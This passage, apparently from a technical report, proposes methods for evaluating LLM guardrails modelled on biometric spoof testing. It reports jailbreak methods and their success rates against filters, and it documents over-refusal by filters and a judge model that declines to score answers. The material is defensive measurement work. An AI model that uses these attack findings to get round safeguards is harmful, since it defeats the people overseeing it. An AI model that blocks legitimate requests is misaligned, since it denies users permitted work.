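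Guardrails can also flag ordinary work. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports that a combination of two guardrail methods wrongly flagged 96% of the tasks in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. An FPR is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the sets of harmless prompts used to measure it and gives a separate rate for each.

### Differences by language and region

Language, dialect and occupation affect a text filter more than age and skin tone do. A guardrail counterpart of FIDO's group check would use one threshold for everyone and report the FPR for each language or region, and perhaps for professions such as chemistry and computer security. This check is a proposal, but Chu and colleagues have done part of it for Taiwan.

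Researchers tested guardrails on 665 prompts from Taiwanese sources, 532 of them safe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly blocked 7.0% of the safe prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard blocked 3.9% in its strict mode, and Llama Guard 3 blocked 2.6%. TWGuard, a version of Llama Guard 3 that the researchers had further trained on Taiwanese data, blocked 0.2%, or one prompt. TWGuard had an advantage because its training data came from the same pool as the test prompts.

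Of Qwen3Guard's 21 false alarms, 18 involved politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president, which the annotators considered normal civic discussion. Alibaba had trained Qwen3Guard on a large amount of Mandarin, but a filter that supports a language may not suit everyone who speaks it. Even everyday words can vary in meaning, such as a term that means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often means "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking places.

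The study has no matching test for another region, so it cannot show that these filters block Taiwanese users more often than others. Translating the same requests into several languages would make comparison easier, but it would miss the slang and mixed languages that Chu and colleagues found troublesome. Collecting requests separately in each region avoids that problem, but the groups may also differ in what people ask about.

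### Who decides that a request is legitimate

Testers in a biometric laboratory know which fingers are fake, but testers of an LLM guardrail may not know which requests are legitimate, because a toxicologist and a poisoner can ask the same question about a toxin. A filter that sees only the text has to treat them alike, and the tester cannot tell which of them a block would affect.

Some of the more successful attackers in Anthropic's tests used this overlap by rephrasing forbidden questions to look harmless. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their own grading could not reliably separate harmless knowledge from usable help.

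One solution is to label each request according to a written policy, so that the label does not depend on the sender's intent or other facts about the sender that the tester cannot know. For example, Anthropic's example rules for chemical weapons permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. Under these rules, a student's request for purification instructions is forbidden whatever the reason, so blocking it does not count as an error.

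The FPR then depends on how broad the policy is. The NeMo-style filter's instructions prohibited any message containing code, so some of the blocks counted as false positives may have been correct under those instructions. An operator could also lower its FPR by adopting a policy so broad that most blocked requests count as forbidden. To prevent this, the report should state what share of the sampled traffic the policy forbids.

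Labels also need to be final before the filter runs. Otherwise a tester could decide that a blocked request seems suspicious after all and relabel it as an attack. FIDO's rule on suspected misuse prevents much the same thing.

A second solution is to have several people apply the policy independently, which also shows how clear the policy is. At least two annotators labelled each prompt that Chu and colleagues sent for human review. The annotators settled disagreements by discussion, and the researchers dropped prompts marked "Not Sure". This produces clean labels but removes the cases a filter is most likely to get wrong.

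Test results would be more informative if they included annotators' disagreement about which requests are legitimate. Suppose annotators unanimously call 900 requests legitimate and are split on another 60. The filter blocks 9 of the 900 and 24 of the 60. Its false positive rate is 1.0% if the tester excludes the disputed requests and 3.4% (33/960) if the tester counts them as legitimate. Publishing both figures would show how much the result depends on the disputed requests.

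The third solution is a separate category for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Qwen3Guard already has a "controversial" class between safe and unsafe, and the operator decides whether to block it. Chu and colleagues report that blocking this class roughly tripled the FPR on their test.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is a test of biology requests built around such categories. Each of its 47 sets contains three prompts that pose the same protein-design task for different targets: a human protein (benign), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), and a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls (dual-use). Fixed rules based on public databases assign the category, so the label does not depend on guesses about the sender.

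The prompts were sent to 19 models through the providers' public interfaces, so the results describe whole services, not just their filters. Refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%. The models were also tested on a separate set of 15 prompts that any well-designed system should refuse. Three models refused only 1 of 75 attempts on these, so their low refusal rates on legitimate questions came from refusing almost nothing.

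Three LLM judges classified the answers and agreed closely, with a mean score of 0.887 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but they judged only whether a model had refused, not whether it should have. Weidener and colleagues also rank models by subtracting the refusal rate on benign prompts from the rate on dual-use prompts. This counts every dual-use refusal as a success, even though those prompts describe legitimate research. Reporting the refusal rate for each category is safer and lets the operator decide how much dual-use blocking is acceptable.

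The three solutions work best together. The policy defines which requests are clearly legitimate, dual-use or forbidden, and several annotators apply it. Only blocked requests in the clearly legitimate category count towards the FPR. The report also has to give the size of the dual-use category, because a tester could otherwise hide false positives by labelling them dual-use.

### Why most alarms can be false

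Even a low false positive rate (FPR) can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are attacks. Its filter catches 95% of the attacks and has an FPR of 0.5%. The filter would flag 95 attacks and about 5,000 legitimate requests, so about 98% of its alarms would be false.

True alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

False alarms = 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

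Only 95 of about 5,095 alarms (1.9%) are real attacks. If the FPR fell to 0.05%, there would be about 500 false alarms, and 16% of all alarms would be real attacks.

Precision measured on a test set can be misleading because it depends on the proportion of unsafe requests. In the Taiwanese test, where one prompt in five was unsafe, 99.2% of TWGuard's alarms were correct. With the same error rates but only one unsafe request in 10,000, fewer than 5% would be correct. Recall and FPR do not depend on this proportion in the same way, so they are better figures to carry over from a test to a live service if the kinds of requests are similar.

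The consequences of 5,000 false alarms depend on what the service does next. When a phone wrongly rejects its owner, the owner tries again, and FIDO's rules allow several attempts within one transaction. But an LLM user who rewords a blocked question looks much like an attacker probing the filter. If the service also monitors accounts for repeated blocks, one false alarm could get a legitimate user suspended.

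## Building the attack set and reporting the worst attack type

A laboratory can recruit honest users from the general public, but it has no comparable population of attacks to sample. It has to choose which fakes to make or which jailbreaks to run, and a detector that does well against one selection may be useless against another.

### Species and series of fake fingers

Fake fingers made with the same recipe belong to one species, even if they copy different people's fingerprints. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) also treats a type of fingertip alteration as one species when several test subjects have it.

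A series is a narrower group of fakes that share both the production method and the ridge pattern, such as ten gelatine casts of the same thumb. If results vary within a series, the cause is probably the casting or the way the tester pressed the fake on the sensor. If one series does much better than another of the same species, the ridges it copies may be easier to reproduce. ISO/IEC note that using several people can show how generally a production method works, but also adds variation from their individual traits.

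Each species has its own APCER. ISO/IEC summarise these rates by taking the APCER of the most successful species within a given attack potential, a rating of the effort an attack requires. If four species of similar attack potential have APCERs of 0%, 1%, 2% and 30%, the summary figure is 30%, although the average is about 8%.

### Why an average can favour the weaker system

ISO/IEC give an example in which a laboratory presents ten species of attack 100 times each to two systems. System 1 detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth. System 2 detects 85% of the attacks from each species.

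| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detected, first nine species | 100% | 85% |
| Detected, tenth species | 0% | 85% |
| Detected, all attacks | 90% | 85% |
| APCER of the worst species | 100% | 15% |

System 1 has the better average but is worse in a security analysis, because anyone who learns about the tenth species can get in every time. But if the operator can keep attackers from using that species, for example by posting a guard who would notice a mask, System 1 becomes the better choice, since all ten species sometimes defeat System 2.

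The benchmark by Wang and colleagues contains a real case of System 1. GuardReasoner, used as an output filter, had an average ASR of 14.1% across nine attack methods, but the average for eight of them was only 4.0%. The ninth was X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan and adjust a conversation over many turns. Its ASR was 95.0% with the filter and 91.0% on the unprotected model, so the filter gave no visible protection against this method.

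GradientCuff, a guardrail that uses the model's gradients to detect attacks, had almost the same average ASR (14.8%), but its ASR on X-Teaming was 64.0%. A buyer comparing only the averages would see a difference of less than one point and miss the 31-point gap on the worst method. X-Teaming adapts to its target, so each guardrail faced a different set of 100 conversations.

### Why testers assume the worst

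Any material that can hold a ridge pattern could become a fake finger, and its age, thickness, moisture and temperature can all affect the detector. ISO/IEC estimates that current materials alone could yield tens of thousands of species, which would take hundreds of thousands of presentations to test properly. The resulting error rates still would not apply to a new material. An average over the tested species therefore describes only the fakes the laboratory chose to make, and is weak evidence about attacks in general.

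The quality of a fake is also hard to predict. A fake can produce a cleaner image than a real finger, and nobody has a good model of attackers' skill. ISO/IEC consider it reasonable, at least in a security evaluation, to assume that the attacker always uses the best possible fake. This assumption gives a minimum detection rate for the species tested and reduces the number of tests needed. An APCER above zero proves only that a species can succeed, since the rate also depends on the tester's skill.

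These reasons apply at least as strongly to jailbreaks. Text is easy to vary, so the possible attacks are even harder to list. A working jailbreak can also spread online for others to copy, whereas someone trying to fool a fingerprint reader has to make a new fake for each victim.

Under the worst-species rule, adding an attack species can raise the reported rate but never lower it, so a vendor who tests three weak species may get a better figure than one who tests thirty strong ones. The figure is meaningful only if the vendor does not control which species are tested.

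### How FIDO chooses and checks its fakes

Under the FIDO Alliance's rules, the laboratory selects 14 species, six easier and eight harder, and must tailor four of the harder ones to the product. The Alliance's biometric secretariat approves the selection and ensures that different laboratories use roughly equivalent species. The laboratory then makes one fake of each species for each of 15 enrolled people, or 210 in total.

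FIDO defines species narrowly. Gelatine casts made from two different recipes count as two species, as do fingerprint images printed on two different printer models. Enhancing an image before printing it, or coating a cast, also creates a new species.

Each fake or batch of fakes must pass a validity check before the laboratory uses it. The laboratory confirms that the fake has captured the ridge pattern, is properly prepared and performs as expected. It can score the quality of the fingerprint image that the fake produces, or present the fake to a different biometric system that has no PAD, or has it switched off, and see whether the fake matches. Without such a check, a fingerprint reader could achieve a low IAPAR just because the laboratory made bad casts. The laboratory also has to document how it decided the fakes were valid, and should replace any that degrade.

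### What counts as a species for a guardrail

The proposed counterpart of a species is the set of attacks made by applying one method to many harmful requests. The method corresponds to the recipe for the fake fingerprint, and the request to its ridge pattern. Several attacks made with the same method for the same request would form a series.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use a notation that fits this definition. They write P for a harmful request and τ for a transformation that turns it into an attack, τ(P). If D is the set of harmful requests in the test, then:

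species = all attacks τ(P), where P is in D and one method produced every τ

Some methods apply the same τ to every request, for example by adding the same text. Others search for a new τ each time. Both fit the definition, as long as the method stays the same.

Every attack species should use the same set of requests, D. Otherwise, one species may look worse than another only because its requests were milder. Wang and colleagues do this for only six of their nine methods.

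Testers should also remove any request that the model could answer without breaking the guardrail's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of jailbreak methods. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of these prompts had "succeeded" without any jailbreak. Some were plainly harmless, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Ten of the prompts concerned political activities, and they found that answering one of these would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable.

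#### Where one species ends and another begins

Broad attack families are too coarse to serve as species. Wang and colleagues classify GCG and AutoDAN as optimisation-based attacks because both refine a prompt by trial and error, but GCG adds an unreadable string of characters while AutoDAN produces readable text. TAP and LLM-Fuzzer belong to the family that uses another language model to write attacks. The table gives the PGR of two input filters, Prompt Guard and GradSafe, for each attack.

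| Attack | Family | Prompt Guard | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Optimisation | 8% | 77% |
| AutoDAN | Optimisation | 42% | 4% |
| TAP | Written by a model | 94% | 58% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | Written by a model | 0% | 58% |

Averaging TAP and LLM-Fuzzer would give Prompt Guard a PGR of 47%, which describes its performance on neither.

FIDO's rule that any alteration creates a new species would be too fine for text, where changing a single word is an alteration. A workable compromise is to write down the attack method before the test and treat everything it produces as one species. If two versions of the method then give clearly different results, the tester should report them separately. The tester should also publish the result for the original species, because the decision to split it must not depend on which version makes the product look better.

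A combination of methods, such as translating a request and disguising its purpose, should count as its own species, because a filter that stops each method separately may miss the combination. FIDO treats a coated cast in much the same way. But fourteen methods give 91 possible pairs, so a tester would have to select a few and explain the choice.

A thousand prompts written by an attacking LLM may share little wording, but they still come from one production method. That method consists of the attacking model, its instructions and settings, the model it tested prompts on, the judge used to guide it and the number of attempts allowed. Changing any of these could change the strength of the attack as much as a new gelatine recipe changes a cast.

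Jailbreaks collected from the internet don't share a single recipe. The 1,000 in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues came from many people using different techniques. They are a useful sample of what users have tried, but their average is a poor measure of the worst type among them. A tester could sort them by technique or report them separately from the species.

### Checking that an attack works without the guardrail

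To adapt FIDO's check with PAD switched off, the tester sends each attack to the same model without the guardrail. The attack is valid only if the model produces harmful output.

Most attacks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues would fail this check. Without a guardrail, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 2% of the AutoDAN prompts, 7.8% of the collected jailbreaks and 13% of the GCG prompts. Across all nine methods, about 406 of 2,515 attacks (16%) worked. An input filter's PGR on this set therefore mostly reflects how the filter treats prompts that would not have drawn a harmful answer anyway.

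Blocking prompts that would have failed anyway can make a filter look far more useful than it is. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, on 800 attack prompts aimed at Llama-2-7b-chat. The probe blocked 514 of them, but the pattern of successes and failures was almost the same as with no safeguard (a correlation of 0.965), because nearly all the blocked prompts would have failed without it. Another filter blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded, and the correlation fell to 0.520.

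The validity check has complications that FIDO's does not. Because a model's answers vary, an attack that works one time in ten will usually fail a single check. The tester should run each attack several times and record how often it works. The tester should also record how many attacks of each species were discarded. If only 2 of a method's 100 attacks were valid, a PGR of 50% on those 2 is weak evidence that the species is dangerous.

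Which attacks pass also depends on the model. A fake finger that fails to match on a reference system is usually a bad fake, but a jailbreak that fails against a cautious model may work well against a compliant one. A vendor who sells a filter for many models should have the attacks checked on the most compliant of them. An outside tester cannot switch off the guardrail on a hosted service, so the provider may have to supply a version without it.

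Discarded attacks can still matter if a guardrail alters the prompt. On Llama-2, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested an aggregator, which like SmoothLLM has the model answer several altered copies of each prompt. On one set of 100 attacks, 23 succeeded only with the aggregator and 12 only without it. The difference could be due to chance, but a test restricted to valid attacks would have excluded all 23. Evaluators should therefore also run the full set when a guardrail changes the prompt.

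### How automated judges decide that an attack succeeded

A fingerprint reader either unlocks or does not, but someone has to judge whether an LLM's answer is harmful, both in the validity check and when measuring ASR. Measuring an input filter's PGR requires a judge only for the validity check, because the filter's decision to block or pass is recorded automatically.

The simplest judges look for standard refusal phrases and count any answer without one as a successful attack. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a case where this fails. A model was asked for an advertisement encouraging children to eat laundry detergent and instead warned parents of the danger. The warning did not begin with a refusal phrase, so the judge recorded a successful jailbreak.

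Most researchers now ask another LLM whether the answer fulfils the request, but these judges can also be wrong. In one example, a model was asked about secretly using other people's devices to mine cryptocurrency. It gave advice on protecting a hacked wallet instead, and the LLM judge still counted the attack as a success.

Davis and colleagues ran the same attack, I-GCG, with three small open models as judges, and reported an ASR of 6% with Qwen, 10% with Ministral and 88% with Gemma. Each judge also guided its own run of the attack, so the runs produced different prompts and the gap does not come only from how the judges scored answers. But the judges also disagreed on a fixed set of answers that people had labelled. Gemma wrongly counted 38% of generic refusals as successes. Qwen made this mistake on only 3%, but it missed 74% of the substantive harmful answers.

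In their alternative, an LLM reads only the answer and works out which request it would fulfil. The LLM then compares this reconstruction with each of five similar decoy requests, and the attack counts as successful if the reconstruction is closer to the original request in most of the comparisons. This narrowed the range for I-GCG to between 36% and 48%, and the method made almost no mistakes on refusals. However, it often missed harmful answers that were incomplete or did not reveal the original request. Missed successes make the product look safer than it is, which is a serious fault in a safety test, and Davis and colleagues advise against using the method alone to certify a model.

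#### How accurate the judges are

Published estimates of judge accuracy vary widely. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a paper on jailbreak defence, compares the judgments of several large commercial and open models with the majority view of three human experts on 50 randomly chosen answers per attack type. GPT-4o had the highest agreement score, 0.983.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse performance by automated judges. It uses human labels for 6,642 answers from four models under several kinds of attack. An automated judge had already marked all the answers as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.) On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four specialised judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

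The two results are less contradictory than they seem. A random sample contains many obvious refusals, which are easy to classify. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out every answer the first judge labelled safe, so the remaining cases were unusually difficult. It also tested older specialised classifiers instead of large general models. Its accuracy figures do not describe a typical set of answers, but they show that most of the answers a judge flags as unsafe can be safe.

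Using several judges does not solve the problem. For some types of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, probably because they share the same weaknesses. An attack can also benefit from these weaknesses by accident. For example, Best-of-N sends many altered versions of a prompt until the judge reports a success, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

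#### Why judge errors can pick out the wrong species

Chouldechova and colleagues show how these errors affect ASR. Let α be the true success rate. The judge recognises a share h of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures as successes. On average, the tester will measure:

measured ASR = h × α + f × (1 − α)

In their example, half the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured ASR is still 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because h is 76% and f is 16% on the first, while h is 90% and f is 30% on the second, a difference that can't be seen from the judge's accuracy alone.

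Under the worst-species rule, the tester reports the species with the highest measured success rate, which may be the one the judge misgrades most often. Suppose two species each succeed 10% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes in each. It also counts some failures as successes: 2% for the first species and 20% for the second, whose answers are often garbled. The measured rates are then 10.8% and 27%, so the tester reports the second species although both succeed equally often.

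First species: 0.90 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 10.8%

Second species: 0.90 × 10% + 0.20 × 90% = 27%

The second species looks more than twice as dangerous, although the guardrail handles both equally well. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each attack method and target system. People must therefore label a sample of answers from every species, including answers the judge considered harmless, because labelling only the answers it flagged as harmful would reveal false successes but not missed ones.

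### A test of seven layered safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested several safeguards against different kinds of attack and kept track of their judge's errors. Their main target was Vicuna-7B-v1.5, an older open model that is fairly easy to jailbreak. They later repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily. The seven safeguards were:

- a guard model, an LLM with 8 billion parameters trained to classify prompts and answers
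- two probes, one reading the model's middle layer and the other an early layer
- a likelihood filter, which flags improbable strings of text
- a simple statistic that looks for odd characters and words
- a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse
- the aggregator described above

The researchers set the adjustable thresholds to block 1% of a separate set of 805 ordinary instructions. Every attack started from the same 100 harmful requests. The first condition used the requests unchanged, and the second added the same precomputed string of characters to each. In the third, a genetic search combined readable sentences into a prompt and improved it against each safeguard in turn. In the fourth, an attacking LLM used the target's replies to rewrite its prompts. The researchers ran each test three times, so each rate below comes from 300 attempts.

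| Safeguard on Vicuna | Unchanged request | Fixed string | Genetic search | LLM rewriting | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 32% | 74% | 22% | 74% |
| Likelihood filter | 7% | 0% | 72% | 24% | 72% |
| Refusal prompt | 3% | 13% | 75% | 7% | 75% |
| Aggregator | 3% | 5% | 65% | 19% | 65% |
| Guard model | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% | 19% |

The two probes and the odd-text statistic, which the table omits, also left the genetic search's success rate almost unchanged, at 73% to 75%.

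The likelihood filter behaves much like System 1. It blocked every prompt with the fixed string and none of the prompts from the genetic search, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that used only the fixed string.

The guard model reduced the genetic search's success rate from 74% to 3%, so a tester who used only that attack would have reported a worst rate of 3%. Adding LLM rewriting raised the worst rate to 19%. LLM rewriting had a success rate of only 22% against the unprotected model, so the guard model may have provided little protection against it. The comparison is imperfect because each safeguard faced its own search, and the searches against safeguards started with prompts already optimised against the unprotected model. The attacking LLM also tried a median of only 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search, so a longer attack might have succeeded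 more often.

In a statistical model of the genetic-search results, the particular harmful request accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded. This is a strong reason to use the same requests for every attack species.

#### What the layers achieved together

If two safeguards each let through 10% of attacks and failed independently, only 1% of attacks should pass both. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that safeguards tended to fail on the same requests. Among pairs that did not include the guard model, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.65. But two runs of the attack on the unprotected model also had a correlation of 0.62, so much of the overlap probably arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others.

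When the researchers attacked the six safeguards other than the guard model as one system, 57% of attacks got through. Tests of each safeguard alone had suggested 47%, the share of requests on which all six failed. A tester therefore cannot work out the ASR of a layered system from tests of its parts.

Adding the guard model lowered the rate for the full stack to 2%, only one point below the 3% for the guard model alone. The full stack was also much less useful to legitimate users. It refused 83% of harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, compared with 8% for the unprotected model, and it refused 398 of 400 prompts from OR-Bench.

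#### When the judge refuses to judge

In this study, an LLM judge scored each distinct answer five times, and the majority decided. It refused to score 240 of 8,003 answers, apparently because the material was too harmful. These refusals were concentrated where attacks worked. The genetic search accounted for 197 of them, and 152 of those turned out to be successful attacks.

A program that checks only for a "harmful" verdict would record these refusals as safe answers. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, this would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for each safeguard affected. For the unprotected model, the ASR would have been 66% instead of 74%. The guard model's ASR would have stayed at 3%, because the guard model blocked almost everything before it reached the judge. Its apparent benefit would therefore have shrunk from 71 points to 63.

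The researchers sent the 240 answers to a second LLM from another developer, which scored them all and judged 167 to be successful attacks. They also published the range of success rates that would result from counting every refusal as a failure or as a success. For the unprotected model, this range was 66% to 75%. Other testers could easily adopt both practices.

One of the researchers then labelled 618 answers without seeing the automated judges' verdicts and found 494 successful attacks, compared with the judges' 402. The judges mostly missed successes, the opposite of the main error in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so no standard correction would suit every test. The sample deliberately included many difficult answers, and only one person labelled it. Using the human labels where available raised the ASR by at most 6 points for any safeguard. Errors of that size cannot explain the drop from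 74% for the unprotected model to 3% with the guard model, but they could matter for the aggregator, whose ASR of 65% was only 9 points below the unprotected model's.

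## Grading attacks by the effort they need

A face-recognition lock that opens for a printed photo is less secure than one that only a custom silicone mask can fool, even if both attacks work equally often. The worst-species rule therefore compares only attacks of similar attack potential, a rating of the effort an attack needs. Biometric evaluators took this rating from general IT security and have adapted it in several ways, some of which would suit guardrails.

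### The Common Criteria points table

Common Criteria is an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. An evaluator looks for attacks that defeat the product, gives each one points for five kinds of effort, and adds them up. The easiest successful attack determines how resistant the product is. For fingerprint readers, Common Criteria's *Characterizing Attacks to Fingerprint Verification Mechanisms* (2011) has this table:

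| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to one day 0, one week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity (access to the product) | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
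| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A product gets no rating if an attack scoring below 20 points succeeds against it. If the easiest successful attack scores 20 to 27, the product resists attackers of "Basic" potential. Scores of 28 to 34 correspond to "Enhanced-Basic", 35 to 42 to "Moderate", and anything above 42 to "High".

In one of the worked examples, an attacker uses a fake finger cast from a mould of the victim's finger against a reader with very good liveness detection. The attacker first has to experiment with materials until one reliably fools the reader, and then has to make and present the fake.

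| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a month: 4 | under a day: 0 |
| Expertise | proficient: 3 | proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | nearly sensitive: 5 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | nearly difficult: 6 | easy: 1 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | standard: 0 |
| Total | 18 | 4 |

The sum is 22, so the reader resists Basic attackers. In Common Criteria's other examples, the same kind of attack scores 10 against a reader with ordinary liveness detection and 1 against a reader with none. Neither of those readers would get a rating.

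Half of the 22 points have little to do with how well the detector works. The attacker earns 5 for learning secrets about it and 6 for obtaining a reader that the vendor sells only to institutions. If the vendor put the same reader in a phone on general sale, those 6 points would disappear and the total would fall to 16, below the minimum for any rating.

### Why finding and repeating get separate scores

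BEAT (Biometrics Evaluation and Testing), an EU-funded project that began in 2012, adapted the points method to biometrics. *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks* (Tekampe, Merle and colleagues, 2014), written for that project, explains why a single score for each attack is not enough. Finding an attack may take months of research, but once it is published, copying it can be quick and easy. Smart card evaluators had already dealt with this by scoring two phases.

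The identification phase covers finding the attack and showing that it works. It ends with something like step-by-step instructions. In the exploitation phase, the attacker, possibly a different and less skilled person, uses those instructions against a real target.

For fake fingers, the attacker in the first phase tries to find what Tekampe and colleagues call a "golden fake", a recipe that gets past a particular reader almost every time within a few tries. They count working time only in this phase. They rate the second phase by how many tries the fake needs: one to three is easy, five to ten is medium and more than 50 is difficult.

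The same attack can have several scores, since a layman may need weeks to make a fake that a proficient attacker could make in a day. Tekampe and colleagues recommend rating every plausible route and keeping the lowest score, because attackers will choose the easiest route.

BEAT's list of factors later also included access to the victim's biometric trait. Common Criteria's fingerprint examples leave this out and assume the attacker already has the print or mould. CEN's *European requirements for biometric products* (2024), a working draft from the European standards body, assigns points to it. A face photo or voice recording that an attacker can find online scores 0. A trait that takes several controlled captures, perhaps with some social engineering, scores 4, and one that requires special equipment and the victim's full cooperation scores 8.

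### FIDO's Levels A, B and C

The FIDO Alliance replaces the points with three levels. It does not count knowledge of the product or access to it, because an attacker can buy a phone like the victim's. It also does not separate the effort of finding an attack from the effort of repeating it.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | up to a day | up to a week | more than a week |
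| Skill | layman | proficient | one or more experts |
| Equipment | standard | standard or specialised | specialised or bespoke |
| Access to the victim's trait | immediate or easy | moderate | difficult |
| Fingerprint example | printed image of a fingerprint | gelatine or silicone cast | high-resolution 3D-printed finger |
| Face example | photo on paper or a screen | paper mask, or video of the victim | silicone or theatrical mask |

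An attack moves up a level if any one factor requires it. For instance, showing a face-recognition system a video of the victim takes no more skill than showing it a photo, but the FIDO Alliance puts the video in Level B because attackers are less likely to have one.

The six easier species in a FIDO test come from Level A and the eight harder ones from Level B, so laboratories test nothing from Level C. A FIDO certificate therefore doesn't show that a product would detect a silicone mask. FIDO also excludes moulds made by pressing a finger directly into soft material, the kind used in the Common Criteria example above.

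### iBeta's levels and the missing levels in the ISO standard

iBeta has its own levels, which depend partly on how much the materials for a fake cost. The table gives the limits from iBeta's 2022 guide.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack species | 6 | 5 |
| Material cost per species | up to $30 | up to $300 |
| Presentations, liveness check only | 900 | 750 |
| Presentations, full system | 360 | 300 |
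| Permitted penetration rate | 0% | 1% |
| Length of project | 4–6 weeks | 6–8 weeks |

If iBeta applies the 1% limit to all 750 presentations together, a product could pass Level 2 with seven successful attacks, all from a single species. With 150 presentations per species, the APCER for that species would be 4.7%.

In June 2025, iBeta introduced Level 3 for face recognition, with looser limits on time and money. Its attacks include custom-made, hyper-realistic masks, and testers can adjust the lighting and surroundings for each attempt, according to the sponsored Biometric Update article *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*. The identity company Yoti made the first product to pass, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*.

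ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not define the levels that vendors often advertise, such as "ISO 30107-3 Level 2". In that standard, "level" refers to how much of the system a laboratory evaluates. Attack-potential ratings come from another standard, ISO/IEC 19989-3, *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020), which includes example calculations in an annex.

iBeta has added to the confusion, since its 2022 guide states that ISO 30107 "establishes two main levels" of testing. Its letters to customers are more accurate. Both iBeta's *IDfy PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2023) and iBeta's *Advance Intelligence PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2024) attribute the level of spoofing technique to the test contract.

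Different organisations grade the same attack differently. Paper masks are typical of iBeta's Level 1 but belong to FIDO's Level B. Silicone masks are typical of iBeta's Level 2. iBeta compares that level to FIDO's Level B, but FIDO puts silicone masks in Level C and does not test them. BixeLab's "Level 3" may not match iBeta's either.

### A draft scale for guardrails

Most of these factors have a counterpart in attacks on guardrails. Working time and skill carry over directly, and knowledge of the product corresponds to knowledge of the filter. The number of queries can stand in for the window of opportunity, since every query gives the operator another chance to notice the attacker.

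For LLM guardrails, computing cost replaces equipment as a grading factor, but the price thresholds have to be much lower. The smart-card method treats equipment costing less than €10,000 as standard, according to *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), a presentation for an industry body that certifies secure hardware and software. Almost any attack on a chatbot would cost less than that.

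A jailbreak does not imitate a particular person, so the biometric factor for access to the victim's trait does not apply. The scale instead needs a factor for reach, the number of different harmful requests one attack works for. Among biometric raters, CEN plans to add a similar factor for replicability, and an editor's note in its draft raises the idea of negative points. O'Donoghue argues that for connected devices, which usually have their own keys, an attack that scales to many devices is the real catastrophe.

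The following scale is a proposal, and testers would have to adjust its steps after trying it on real attacks.

| Factor | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | under 1 hour | 1–8 hours | 8–40 hours | over 40 hours |
| Skill | can use a chat service | can adapt a published attack | can invent an attack | several specialists |
| Knowledge of the filter | public | shared with customers | internal scores or thresholds | secret weights or training data |
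| Queries | up to 10 | up to 1,000 | up to 100,000 | more |
| Computing cost | under $10 | up to $1,000 | up to $100,000 | more |
| Reach (repeating only) | nearly any request | most requests on one subject | a few similar requests | one request |

The tester scores finding an attack and repeating it separately, as in BEAT. Reach counts only towards the score for repeating, because it determines whether the attacker has to start again for each new request. If the developer has published the filter's weights, knowledge of the filter always scores 0.

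Two hypothetical attacks show how the scale works. In the first, an expert spends 30 hours, 2,000 queries and $50 on a reusable prompt that works for nearly any request. In the second, a proficient attacker takes six hours to set up a published search program. The program then uses about 700 queries and $20 to find a prompt for one request, and has to repeat the search for each new request.

| Factor | Reusable prompt: finding | Reusable prompt: repeating | Search program: finding | Search program: repeating |
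|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Skill | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Knowledge of the filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queries | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Computing cost | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reach | – | 0 | – | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

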